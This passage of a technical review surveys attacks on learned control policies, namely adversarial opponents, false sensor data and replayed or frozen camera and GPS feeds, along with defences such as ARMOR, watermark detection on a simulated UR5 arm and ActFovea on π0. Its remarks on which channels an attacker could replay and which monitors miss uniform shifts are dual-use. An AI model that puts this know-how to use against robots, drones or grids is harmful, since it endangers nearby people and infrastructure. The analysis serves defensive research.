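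Masking is close to freezing a single channel for the whole game. Against a normal opponent, it raised the victim's losses by 31 percentage points, even though the frozen pose was an ordinary one, not chosen to cause harm. Replaying a recording of the adversary could do much more harm. The adversary's poses physically occurred, so an attacker could record them and replay them on the opponent channel while the runner faced a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues did not test this, and a recording could not react to the runner as the live adversary did.

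*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes retraining the victim in equal parts against the adversary and a normal opponent, which helped to some extent. The adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 10%, while the normal opponent's rose from 48% to 57%. A new adversary then beat the retrained victim by tripping it, which no change to the victim's observations would prevent.

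### Measuring reliance on a channel

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the victim's reliance on its opponent to build a stronger attack. They estimated how much the opponent's behaviour influenced the victim's choice at each moment, and rewarded their adversary for changing the victim's actions when that influence was greatest. This adversary won 60% of simulated robot games on average, compared with 50% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from targeting those moments, because the older method had no reward for changing the victim's actions.

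Corrupting one input at a time measures reliance more directly. *PredVLA* (2026) did this with a small robot-manipulation model that uses observations to correct its predictions, replacing some of those observations with ones from an unrelated episode. Replacing half of the visual observations changed the success rate by less than 5 percentage points on all three sets of short tasks. Replacing a quarter of the proprioceptive observations lowered it by about 6 and 4 points on two sets and by 50 on the third. This is nearly a replay attack, since the false data are genuine recordings, but most of the proprioceptive data stayed live. Against this model, an attacker would gain little by falsifying camera data, and the effect of falsifying joint-sensor data would vary greatly between tasks.

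This kind of imbalance can come from training. According to *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026), joint readings offer an easy way to reduce the training error, so the network learns to use them and learns less from its images. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removed the joint readings. On real robots, this raised average success from 0% to 85% when the workspace height differed from training, and from 6% to 64% when objects had moved sideways. These policies learned by imitation, and their cameras covered everything relevant to the task. Removing the joint readings also leaves an attacker one fewer channel to replay, but the robot then depends entirely on its cameras.

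A policy can also rely on something much narrower than a whole channel. *Blackout vs. Freeze* tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, by erasing objects from one camera's view while the other camera still showed them. With all inputs intact, the models completed about 95% of their tasks. Success fell to between 36% and 57% when the objects were erased from the scene camera's view, and to 2.7% or less when they were erased from the view of the camera on the robot's wrist. Live joint readings did not help in the wrist-camera case, but they did help when the researchers erased most of the robot's arm from the scene view. π0.5 then succeeded 63.3% of the time with joint readings and 18.7% without.

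An image without objects is roughly what the wrist camera would have recorded over an empty table, so this result is good evidence that replaying such a recording would make the task fail. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous a replay attack would be. The arm more often touched things it should not have, but a recording that showed objects in the wrong places could make it move quite differently.

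Training can change which inputs a policy uses. When the researchers blacked out the scene camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples, the policy completed 94.7% of tasks without that camera. They also adjusted the attention of a policy without this training so that it gave each input the same weight as the trained policy did, but success rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. Directing the network to the live inputs was evidently not enough, because it had not learned how to use them. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) proposes finding the input that dominates a policy and withholding it during training, instead of choosing inputs at random.

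Among these studies of robots, only *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* used a reinforcement learning policy on a physical machine, a small wheeled robot. Three earlier kinds of camera-based backdoor triggered the intended behaviour in 21% to 57% of trials. The paper attributes these low rates to the live laser data, which change the policy's total input from run to run. This would suggest that live laser data could also hinder an attack that replays only camera data, but lighting and camera angle varied too. A trigger designed for such variation worked 83.5% of the time.

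### ARMOR

A designer who expects attacks on particular sensors can train the agent for them. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated drone with four rotors. The attacker can corrupt the drone's GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer or optical flow sensor, which uses a camera to measure horizontal motion, but cannot reach the drone's software or motors.

Training has two stages. In the first, a network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's measured state $o_t$ and privileged information $x_t$ from the simulator: which sensor is under attack, which readings are false, by how much and for how long. It compresses both into a summary $\bar l_t$ of 20 values. The policy learns to fly from this summary through reinforcement learning and never receives the raw readings.

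A real drone has no access to $x_t$, so the second stage trains a student encoder, a recurrent network that receives only the last 200 measured states. Its training minimises

$$\|l_t-\bar l_t\|^2+\|\pi(l_t)-\pi(\bar l_t)\|^2+L_{\text{type}}.$$

The first term makes the student's summary $l_t$ match the teacher's, the second makes the policy choose the same action from either summary, and the third penalises mistakes about the type of attack. The policy stays unchanged. When GPS is under attack, for example, the student could detect that the reported position changes in a way the drone's velocity does not explain, though the experiments do not show which live readings it used.

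Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with HRP and RARL. HRP is a safe reinforcement learning method that uses a learned policy in unsafe regions and a conventional controller elsewhere. RARL trains a policy against a learned adversary. A mission succeeded if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal.

| Sensor attacked | Error added | HRP: success / crash | RARL: success | ARMOR: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
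| GPS | Drift of 1–20 m | 40% / 50% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation of 1–90° | 32% / 60% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation of 0.5–1 m/s² | 30% / 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer | Random, 10–90° | 62% / 15% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow | Random, 0.1–0.5 m/s | 46% / 30% | 83% | 90% |

Neither RARL nor ARMOR crashed in these tests. An ordinary policy without an encoder crashed every time under the GPS and gyroscope attacks. HRP did badly because it estimates safety from the same readings that the attacker falsifies.

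ARMOR outperformed RARL slightly on attacks that both had trained on and by much more on unfamiliar ones. After training only on GPS attacks, ARMOR completed 60% of missions under a gyroscope attack, while RARL completed none. When the accelerometer was also attacked, ARMOR's success rate fell to 50% and it crashed in 10% of missions. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation to attacks on several sensors is limited.

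In their test closest to a GPS replay, the false position gradually departs from the true one. A recording of the same route would do this if the attacker started it when the drone was at the matching point. ARMOR completed 80.7% of these missions without a crash, compared with 63.2% for RARL, but it strayed by 3.2 metres on average instead of 0.1.

Even this test is easier than a replay in one respect. A biased reading is the true position plus an error, so a network that estimates the error can recover the position. A recording contains no information about the drone's present position, so the drone would have to estimate it from its velocity, and small errors would add up for as long as the attack lasted.

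### Frequency control on a power grid

A power grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Local governors on the generators stop the change, and a central controller then adjusts the generators' output to return the frequency to normal. In *DRL²FC*, Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (2024) trained a deep Q-network to act as the central controller, using a simulator that included attacks. The Q-network's only inputs are how far the frequency and the power flow between neighbouring areas deviate from normal.

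The tests of DRL²FC used a simulated grid with two areas. In one scenario, demand rose in area 1 and the attacker then added a constant error to the frequency sensor in area 2. In another, the attacker added pulses to the power-flow sensors in both areas. A third scenario falsified a control signal instead of a measurement. Under attack, three conventional controllers left the true frequency off target, whereas DRL²FC brought it back to normal. The conventional controllers' failure is to be expected of a controller that removes any lasting error in its readings, because correcting a false reading moves the true frequency away from its target.

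Dimitropoulos and colleagues conclude that their agent can distinguish false data from real disturbances. It may have been able to, because connected areas settle at the same frequency, so a constant false reading in one differs from the true reading in the other. However, the agent may only have learned the kinds of attack used in its training. The published plot covers only the scenario with the false frequency reading.

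The result does not readily apply to replay, because these attacks fabricated disturbances, whereas replaying a recording from a calm period would hide a real one. The governors would still stop the frequency from falling further, but the central agent would receive less evidence that it needed restoring.

There have been at least two successors. *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids* (2025) adds an observer that estimates disturbances no sensor measures directly. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) tested a three-area grid with one agent per area. Each agent receives five inputs: the frequency deviation, the power-flow deviation, the generators' mechanical power, and the integral and rate of change of a combined error signal. Random errors in only the first two inputs of one agent severely disturbed its area and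 also affected the others. The effect lasted for several seconds after the attack ended, because the integral had accumulated the disturbance. Dini and colleagues then retrained the agents for 100 episodes on observations altered to lower their expected return, after which the agents kept the frequency within acceptable limits with all three areas under attack.

Three of the five inputs stayed true in this experiment, which makes defense easier than it would be on a real grid. The controller computes the combined error signal from the measured frequency and power flow, so an attacker who controls those two sensors would normally falsify the signal's integral and rate of change as well. Only the mechanical power would remain independent. A replay would affect the same inputs, and the false values would agree with one another.

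In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) show that leaving some inputs true can do little to protect an agent. Their agent receives the voltages across a local grid, the charge of its batteries and its own previous settings for the other equipment. Adding small computed errors to only the voltages raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437. The inputs that stayed true mostly record what the agent had done and contain little information about the resulting voltages.

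### Many inputs from one source

An attacker may be able to falsify everything a policy receives by corrupting one source. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies delivery drones that adjust their speed to keep apart. Each drone receives its own position and those broadcast by up to five neighbours, all of which come from GPS. Corrupted GPS can therefore falsify all the positions at once, in related ways, and leave no independent position to compare them with.

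In their simulation, each observation was false with probability $R$, with position errors of up to 60 metres. A conventionally trained policy had almost no near-collisions until $R$ reached about 0.25, and a policy trained on false observations had almost none until about 0.35. At $R=0.95$, the two policies had about 18 and 5 near-collisions per episode, respectively. The simulation drew each false observation independently, so true ones kept arriving in between, whereas a replay would be persistent. Zongo and colleagues warn that a real attacker could also be persistent, moving the reported position away smoothly, and they expect their method's advantage to shrink in that case.

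### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | Reliance on the false input | Could the true inputs expose it? | Trained to cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked runner | Moderate against a normal opponent | Hardly, before contact | No |
| Objects erased from wrist view | Almost total | Yes, through the scene camera | No |
| ARMOR | High without special training | Probably, through the other sensors | Yes |
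| DRL²FC | High, with only two kinds of input | Possibly, by comparing areas | Yes |
| Drone separation | Total, since GPS supplies every position | No | Yes, for brief errors |

The wrist-camera result shows most clearly that live channels can't be counted on as protection. The policy's input contained the information needed for the task, but the policy still failed almost every time. A designer can check for this before deployment by replacing each channel in turn with data from another episode, as *PredVLA* did, and measuring how much performance drops.

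Such a test is better at identifying which channels matter than at estimating the most harm an attacker could do with them. Against the same adversary, the runner lost 86% of games when it received the adversary's poses and at most 1% when it received a fixed, ordinary pose instead. Reliance on a channel also changes during a task. A robot needs its camera to find an object but may need it much less while carrying the object away, so an average over whole episodes can hide a short period in which a replay would do great harm. As the cart example showed, losing a stabilising channel such as velocity can also cause growing errors that a short test would miss.

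## Experiments that replay recorded observations to a policy

Researchers have rarely replayed recorded observations to a learned policy while it controlled a robot, and the two main tests date from 2026. In the first, the policy controlling a simulated UR5 arm receives recorded video instead of its live camera stream. In the second, a vision-language-action policy receives the same frame repeatedly. The first test kept the joint readings live, and the second apparently did too, so both appear to be single-channel replays.

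### A robot arm next to a person

Parameshwaran and colleagues ran their test in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, where a robot arm has to reach a target while a human arm moves nearby. Thirty times a second, the controller receives a 120 × 160 image with colour and depth, along with 18 trusted numbers: the robot's joint positions and velocities, and the positions of the end of its arm and the target. It returns three numbers between −1 and 1 that determine where the end of the robot arm should go next. The paper calls this a reinforcement learning controller but describes training only for a separate network that sets the watermark.

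The controller gets both the target and the robot arm's own pose from the trusted numbers, so it needs the camera mainly to locate the person. When the camera images are replayed, the robot arm can therefore still find its target, but it avoids the place where the person's arm was in the recording.

Each test used two runs that started from matched states, which would be hard to arrange outside a simulator. At step 60, two seconds in, the policy in one run began to receive the other run's images while its own arm kept moving. On average, the distance between the robot and the person grew in the replayed images while the true distance shrank.

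### Checking images against the watermark

The defence adds a private random watermark $\phi_t$ to each command $u_t$ and checks whether the images show its effect. An encoder compresses each image into 64 numbers, $z_t$, and a latent dynamics network $L$ predicts how those numbers will change:

$$\tilde z_{t+1}=L(z_t,\;u_t+\phi_t).$$

The network then feeds each prediction back in with the next command until it has predicted four images, which cover 0.13 seconds, and starts again from a newly received image. Both networks trained only on clean runs, with and without a watermark, so they need no examples of replay to learn to predict images.

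The errors in the four predictions form a residual $r_j$ of 256 numbers. The detector rescales it, using the mean and covariance from clean runs, to get $\varepsilon_j$. In normal operation, $\varepsilon_j$ should look like 256 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Under replay, the unscaled residual becomes approximately

$$r_j^{A}\approx r'_j+B_j(\phi'-\phi),$$

where $r'_j$ is the ordinary prediction error of the recorded run, and $\phi'$ and $\phi$ are the recorded and live watermarks over the four steps. $B_j$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the commands, and comes from differentiating the network. As in the scalar example in the theory section, both the old and the new watermark end up in the residual. The approximation assumes that the policy's own commands are about the same in both runs.

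The detector calculates a cumulative-sum score from the residuals. It adds each $\varepsilon_j$ to a running total $s_{j-1}$ and shortens the result by a fixed amount $q=0.5$:

$$d_j=s_{j-1}+\varepsilon_j,\qquad s_j=\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{q}{\|d_j\|}\right)d_j.$$

The score is the length of $s_j$, and an alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold chosen for a given false alarm rate.

Separately, the detector maintains a belief $c_j$, the estimated probability that the run is under attack. It starts at 1%, and Bayes' rule updates it after every window of four images:

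$$c_j=\frac{c_{j-1}\kappa_1}{c_{j-1}\kappa_1+(1-c_{j-1})\kappa_0}.$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the likelihood of the new evidence in normal operation, and $\kappa_1$ is its likelihood in an attacked run. The replay may not have begun yet in an attacked run, so $\kappa_1$ mixes the normal and replay distributions. The detector uses an assumed 0.1% chance that the replay begins in any given window.

The cumulative sum does not affect the belief. The detector already has $s_{j-1}$, so $d_j$ adds no information beyond $\varepsilon_j$, and the running total cancels from the likelihoods. All the published detection results come from the belief rather than the cumulative-sum alarm. The alarm may suit the problem less well, because cumulative sums of this kind mainly detect a shift in the average, whereas a replay, by the approximation above, leaves the residual's average unchanged and widens its spread.

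### The learned watermark size

Another network, trained with PPO, sets the strength of the watermark at every step. Its inputs are the encoded image, the current command, the previous strength and the belief. For each of the three numbers in the command, it chooses a standard deviation between 0 and 0.3. The upper end is a large disturbance for a command that only runs from −1 to 1. The network's reward is

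$$-\omega_1\|\phi_t\|_1-\omega_2\|\tilde z^{\text{nom}}_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|_2+\omega_3\,|0.5-c_{t+1}|-\lambda\,[\beta_{\min}-\beta_{t+1}]_+.$$

The first term penalises a strong watermark, and the second penalises any departure from $\tilde z^{\text{nom}}_{t+1}$, the image the network predicts without a watermark. The third rewards a decisive belief. The last applies only when the distance $\beta$ between robot and person falls below a chosen minimum.

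Because of the third term, a belief of 99% earns exactly as much as a belief of 1% in a clean run, so the reward does not discourage confident false alarms. Parameshwaran and colleagues trained the network on both clean and attacked runs and intended the belief to stay low in the clean ones, but the reward does not depend on which kind of run it is.

### How well it detected the replay

| Result in 30 episodes per condition | No watermark | Learned watermark |
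|---|---|---|
| Replay detected, with no earlier alarm | 0 | 29 |
| Clean episodes falsely flagged | 0 | 6 |
| Median delay after the replay began | – | 1.23 s |

In the remaining replay episode, the belief crossed its threshold both before and after the attack began. The median delay was 37 control steps, or about nine windows.

Parameshwaran and colleagues take the zero detections without a watermark as support for using one, although their equations seem to guarantee this result. If neither the live nor the recorded run has a watermark, the term $B_j(\phi'-\phi)$ vanishes and the detector's replay distribution becomes identical to its normal one. Then $\kappa_1=\kappa_0$ and the belief stays at 1% regardless of the images, which also explains why the same column has no false alarms.

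The comparison therefore does not show whether the prediction errors alone would have exposed the replay. They might have, because the policy still receives live joint readings. As the real arm departs from the recorded path, the policy's commands should also depart from the recorded ones, and the network would then predict images that differ from the replayed ones. Running a detector that measured only the size of the residual on the same 30 episodes could have tested this.

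The six false alarms are a more practical problem. With only 30 clean episodes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. If it is 20% and an attack occurs in one episode out of 1,000, the detector gives roughly 200 false alarms for every real one. Some of the 29 detections may also be false alarms that came after the replay started, though these could make up only a small part of the total.

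A false-alarm rate this high also means that the detector's model of normal operation is wrong. The supervisor stops the robot only when the belief that an attack is under way exceeds 90%, and the detection results presumably use the same threshold. For the belief to rise from 1% to 90%, the evidence has to favour an attack by a factor of 891. If the model were correct, the chance of this ever happening in a clean run would be at most 1 in 891, however long the run. The observed rate of six in 30 is about 180 times that limit. One possible cause is error in the covariance of the residual, which has 32,896 separate entries and takes a lot of clean data to estimate well.

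### Stopping the arm

Detection is useful only if something safe happens next. When the belief stays above 90% for a set number of updates, the supervisor takes control from the policy and brings the arm to a damped stop. It starts from the arm's measured velocity and shrinks it at every step,

$$v_{t+1}=(I-\Delta t\,K_d)\,v_t,$$

where $K_d$ sets how quickly the arm slows down. At each step, the supervisor tells the arm to move to its measured position plus $\Delta t\,v_t$. It ignores the camera and drops the watermark.

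A separate test compared 30 replay episodes with the stop and 30 without it. The watermark was on in both conditions.

| Measured on the real (simulated) arm | No stop | Damped stop |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that came within 3 cm of the person | 20 | 0 |
| Minimum clearance | 2.3 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Final clearance | 7.4 cm | 21.0 cm |
| Final mean speed | 14.0 cm/s | 0.3 cm/s |

In this test, the policy itself drove the arm towards the person, without the attacker touching the motors. This supports the earlier argument that a replay on a robot arm needs no accompanying physical attack.

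The paper gives no figure for the same task with live images, so it is less clear how many of the 20 close approaches the replay caused. Some might have happened anyway, particularly with a strong watermark disturbing the arm, but the growing distance in the recorded runs suggests that most would not have.

The supervisor stopped the arm in all 30 episodes, but in two of them it did so before the replay began. Those two count as safe even though the detector was wrong. An arm that stops early keeps its distance whatever the reason for stopping, so the zero in the table is partly due to the supervisor's readiness to stop the arm. The six false alarms show the drawback of that readiness. Parameshwaran and colleagues do not report how often the arm reached its target with the watermark on.

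An arm moving at 14 cm per second travels about 17 cm during the 1.23-second delay. That delay was acceptable in this scene but would be too long for a faster arm or a closer person. Parameshwaran and colleagues leave to future work the case of a person who keeps moving after the robot has stopped.

### What the arm experiment takes for granted

In this design, the policy uses trusted proprioception for live information about its own arm, and the supervisor uses it to locate the arm when it has to stop. If the attacker also replayed the arm's reported position, the damped stop would fail. Once the reference velocity had decayed to zero, the supervisor would keep commanding the arm to move to its reported position. That position would change with the recording, so the arm would follow the recorded motion instead of stopping.

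The design also assumes that the attacker cannot observe the watermark. This assumption matters if the attacker fabricates images, but not if the attacker only replays recorded ones.

The experiment tested only matched recordings. A recording from a different situation would probably be easier to detect, because the policy's commands would differ from the recorded ones and the prediction errors would grow, but it might also do more damage before the detector reacts.

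No one has tried the design on a physical arm, where delays in sensing and movement would make the images harder to predict. The nearest hardware evidence comes from *DynaMark*, whose learned watermark detected replays on a physical stepper motor and on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. Those replays targeted a conventional controller, not a learned policy.

### Late and frozen images on a vision-language-action policy

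Yu and colleagues tested a much larger policy, π0, which learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. They ran 2,000 episodes per condition, 50 on each of 40 simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO collection. π0 produces a short sequence of actions from each observation, and the robot carries out some of them before the policy receives new images.

In the delay test, the images from both cameras arrived three frames late while the joint readings stayed current. The success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2%. ActFovea, the safeguard that Yu and colleagues propose, raised it to 86.0%, recovering about 60% of the loss.

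ActFovea uses the joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in each image and compares this with where it does appear. If the images are late, it shifts them so that the gripper appears in the expected place. It then runs the policy on the shifted images and checks that the resulting movement is smooth and goes in a sensible direction. Without this check, ActFovea improved the success rate by only 2.3 percentage points instead of 9.8. The shift is a crude repair because it moves the whole picture, including objects that have not moved.

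Asking the policy for new actions more often made the delay worse, because each decision still relied on an old image. π0 succeeded 70.7% of the time with a fixed, shorter sequence of actions, compared with 76.2% without this change.

In the freeze test, both cameras repeated one frame from a trigger point until the episode ended. Yu and colleagues sorted the outcomes into three groups.

| System under frozen images | Task completed | Timely safe stop | Unprotected failure |
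|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 3.05% | 0% | 96.95% |
| Simple hold on old or repeated frames | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ActFovea without its stopping rules | 0.65% | 0% | 99.35% |
| ActFovea | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Live joint readings did not save the task, as with the frozen camera in *Blackout vs. Freeze*.

ActFovea detects a freeze from repeated images, old timestamps and the absence of movement that should be visible given the joint readings. It stops trying to repair the images when the evidence is very strong or the run of stale frames is long enough. It then sets the motion commands to zero, sometimes after one small backward movement, and leaves the gripper as it was. The robot carried out an average of 2.0 actions after detection, compared with 259.2 without ActFovea's stopping rules. Total commanded movement fell by 99.87%.

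The perfect score is based on "unprotected failures", which are failed episodes that did not end in a declared stop within the allowed time, whether or not the robot hit anything. The simple hold kept the robot still for 96.55% of its decisions, yet all its episodes count as unprotected because it never ended an episode. Yu and colleagues do not report how often π0 hit anything while its cameras were frozen, so the test shows that the policy fails but not how dangerous the failure is.

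In three sets of undisturbed episodes, π0's success rate was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points higher with the ActFovea safeguard than without it. Frequent unnecessary stops, like those of the UR5 detector, would have lowered the success rate with ActFovea.

Setting motion commands to zero also has an advantage over the UR5's damped stop, since it does not require a correct reading of the arm's position. An arm can safely stand still in most situations, but neither response would suit a flying drone or a walking robot, which need working feedback to stay up.

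### From a repeated frame to a moving recording

A recording that shows movement would remove most of the clues present in the freeze test, and an attacker who can rewrite the timestamps can make the recorded frames look new. ActFovea could still compare the gripper in the picture with the live joint readings, which should reveal the replay once the real arm has left the recorded path.

However, that comparison might lead ActFovea to the wrong response. Late images also make the gripper appear away from its expected position, so ActFovea could classify the recording as a delay, shift the old images to match the live arm and carry on with the task. Yu and colleagues did not test this, and the result would probably depend on how closely the recording resembled the present scene.

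How long the images stay frozen also matters. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested imitation-trained diffusion policies under brief camera faults in simulation. The main policy replanned every two control steps, so seven or eight overlapping plans covered each action, and the robot averaged them. Freezing the cameras in short, recurring bursts lowered the success rate by at most 8 percentage points. Blank images did far more harm. When two of every seven plans came from blank frames, the success rate for putting a can in a bin fell from 100% to 51%.

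A frame that is a fraction of a second old is still nearly correct, and the policy corrects any resulting error when it receives the next live image. Under the permanent freeze on π0, the frame became increasingly outdated and no live image followed. The two figures come from different policies and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they fit the earlier results from the water tanks.

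Jiang proposes taking the median of the overlapping plans instead of their average. As long as fewer than half of the plans covering an action are false, the median stays within the range of the good ones, however extreme the false ones are. With blank frames in two of every seven plans, using the median raised the success rate from 51% to 69%. The guarantee would fail almost immediately against a lasting replay, because by the fourth plan after the switch, at least half of the plans for the current action come from recorded images.

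Jiang also proves that monitors that look for disagreement between overlapping plans cannot detect an attack that shifts every plan for a given moment by the same amount. However large the shift, the plans disagree no more than before. In one test, a visible patch in the scene cut a policy's success rate to 4%. One published monitor never raised an alarm, and another raised one in 2% of episodes.

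A replay can have a similar effect without meeting that exact condition. Under a full-state replay, a deterministic policy makes the same overlapping plans as in the recorded run, so the plans agree with each other as well as they did then. If the attacker replays only the camera images, the live joint readings may make the plans disagree somewhat, which gives a defender another reason to keep at least one channel out of an attacker's reach.

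### No direct test of full-state replay

There appears to be no published experiment in which someone recorded everything a deep reinforcement learning policy receives and played it all back while the policy was in control. This holds for robots, drones, process control, power grids, driving and games. Such a test could exist under another name, for example as a study of sensor faults.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) may be the nearest published work. It compared eight methods for detecting unusual conditions. The policy was a deep Q-network that landed a simulated spacecraft using eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg was touching the ground. In one test, every number was up to 10 steps out of date from step 166 onwards.

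This was the hardest of the five observation faults to detect. The best method, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, scored 0.697. The score is the probability that a delayed step looks more suspicious than a clean one from the same moment in the flight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For noise, missing values and two other faults in the observations, the best methods scored at least 0.997. Methods that examine each state alone cannot detect old states, because these look unusual only in relation to the actions around them.

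However, the policy never acted on the delayed data. Mittag and colleagues let it fly normally and altered the records afterwards, so the test cannot show how a delay affects a landing. Altering the records afterwards also makes detection easier than in a full-state replay, because the policy chose its actions from the true states and they do not match the delayed ones. Under a full-state replay, a deterministic policy would choose actions that match the replayed states, so even this mismatch would disappear after the splice.

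Other experiments do replay recorded data to a working controller, but not to a learned policy. Raeispour, Yan and Meegahapola (2026), in *Cyber-Resilient Frequency Control of VSGs Using Adaptive Learning Control*, simulated four inverters that exchange frequency readings to keep a small grid at 50 Hz. The attacker recorded one inverter's readings and sent them in a loop to its neighbour. The resulting error in the neighbour's control signal is proportional to

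$$\omega_j(t-\tau)-\omega_j(t),$$

the recorded frequency minus the current one. The delay $\tau$ stays constant while the loop plays and jumps by the loop's length each time it restarts.

The grid's frequency began to oscillate as if the load had changed, although it had not. A replay can therefore mimic a disturbance as well as hide one. The controller under attack is conventional, and Raeispour and colleagues use a neural network only in the defence, where it estimates the error caused by the replay and subtracts it.

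The same seems to be true of *A Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Scheme For CAV Under Changing Driving Environment* (2023), which simulates a line of connected cars. The attacker recorded seven seconds of the second car's signal to the third, then repeated it. The third car followed the wrong acceleration and disrupted the line's spacing. The detector flagged the attack within five seconds.

Other experiments give a deep reinforcement learning policy invented data instead of recorded observations. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) sent invented vehicle reports to traffic lights controlled by policies trained with PPO. With a budget of ten vehicles, the attack raised the average wait across five trained policies from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The attacker chose its reports using an imitation of the controller that was only 79% accurate. Replaying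 genuine reports recorded in a busy hour might mislead the same policies without any imitation, but the experiment did not test this.

*Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tests a false joint reading with the rest of the data live, the reverse of the UR5 test. One shoulder sensor of a simulated arm always reported −1.5 radians, regardless of the joint's actual position. The arm became less accurate and took longer to reach its goal. Because the experiment froze a single joint's reading at an arbitrary value, it provides little evidence about an attacker who replays a consistent recording of all the joints.

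Apparently no such test has been run in process control, although a suitable simulator exists. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated cooling plant for training reinforcement learning agents, with an option to freeze selected sensors for a random time. Its designers added the option because they had seen sensors freeze in real plants. They treat a frozen sensor as missing information, and the other sensors keep working.

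The closest evidence on the damage a replay attack could do is the perfect illusory attack by Franzmeyer and colleagues, but they tested it only on four small control tasks without cameras and did not run it as a replay. Parameshwaran and colleagues already had paired runs of the UR5 from matched states, so they could have tested the damage directly, without new equipment, by replaying the 18 trusted numbers along with the images.
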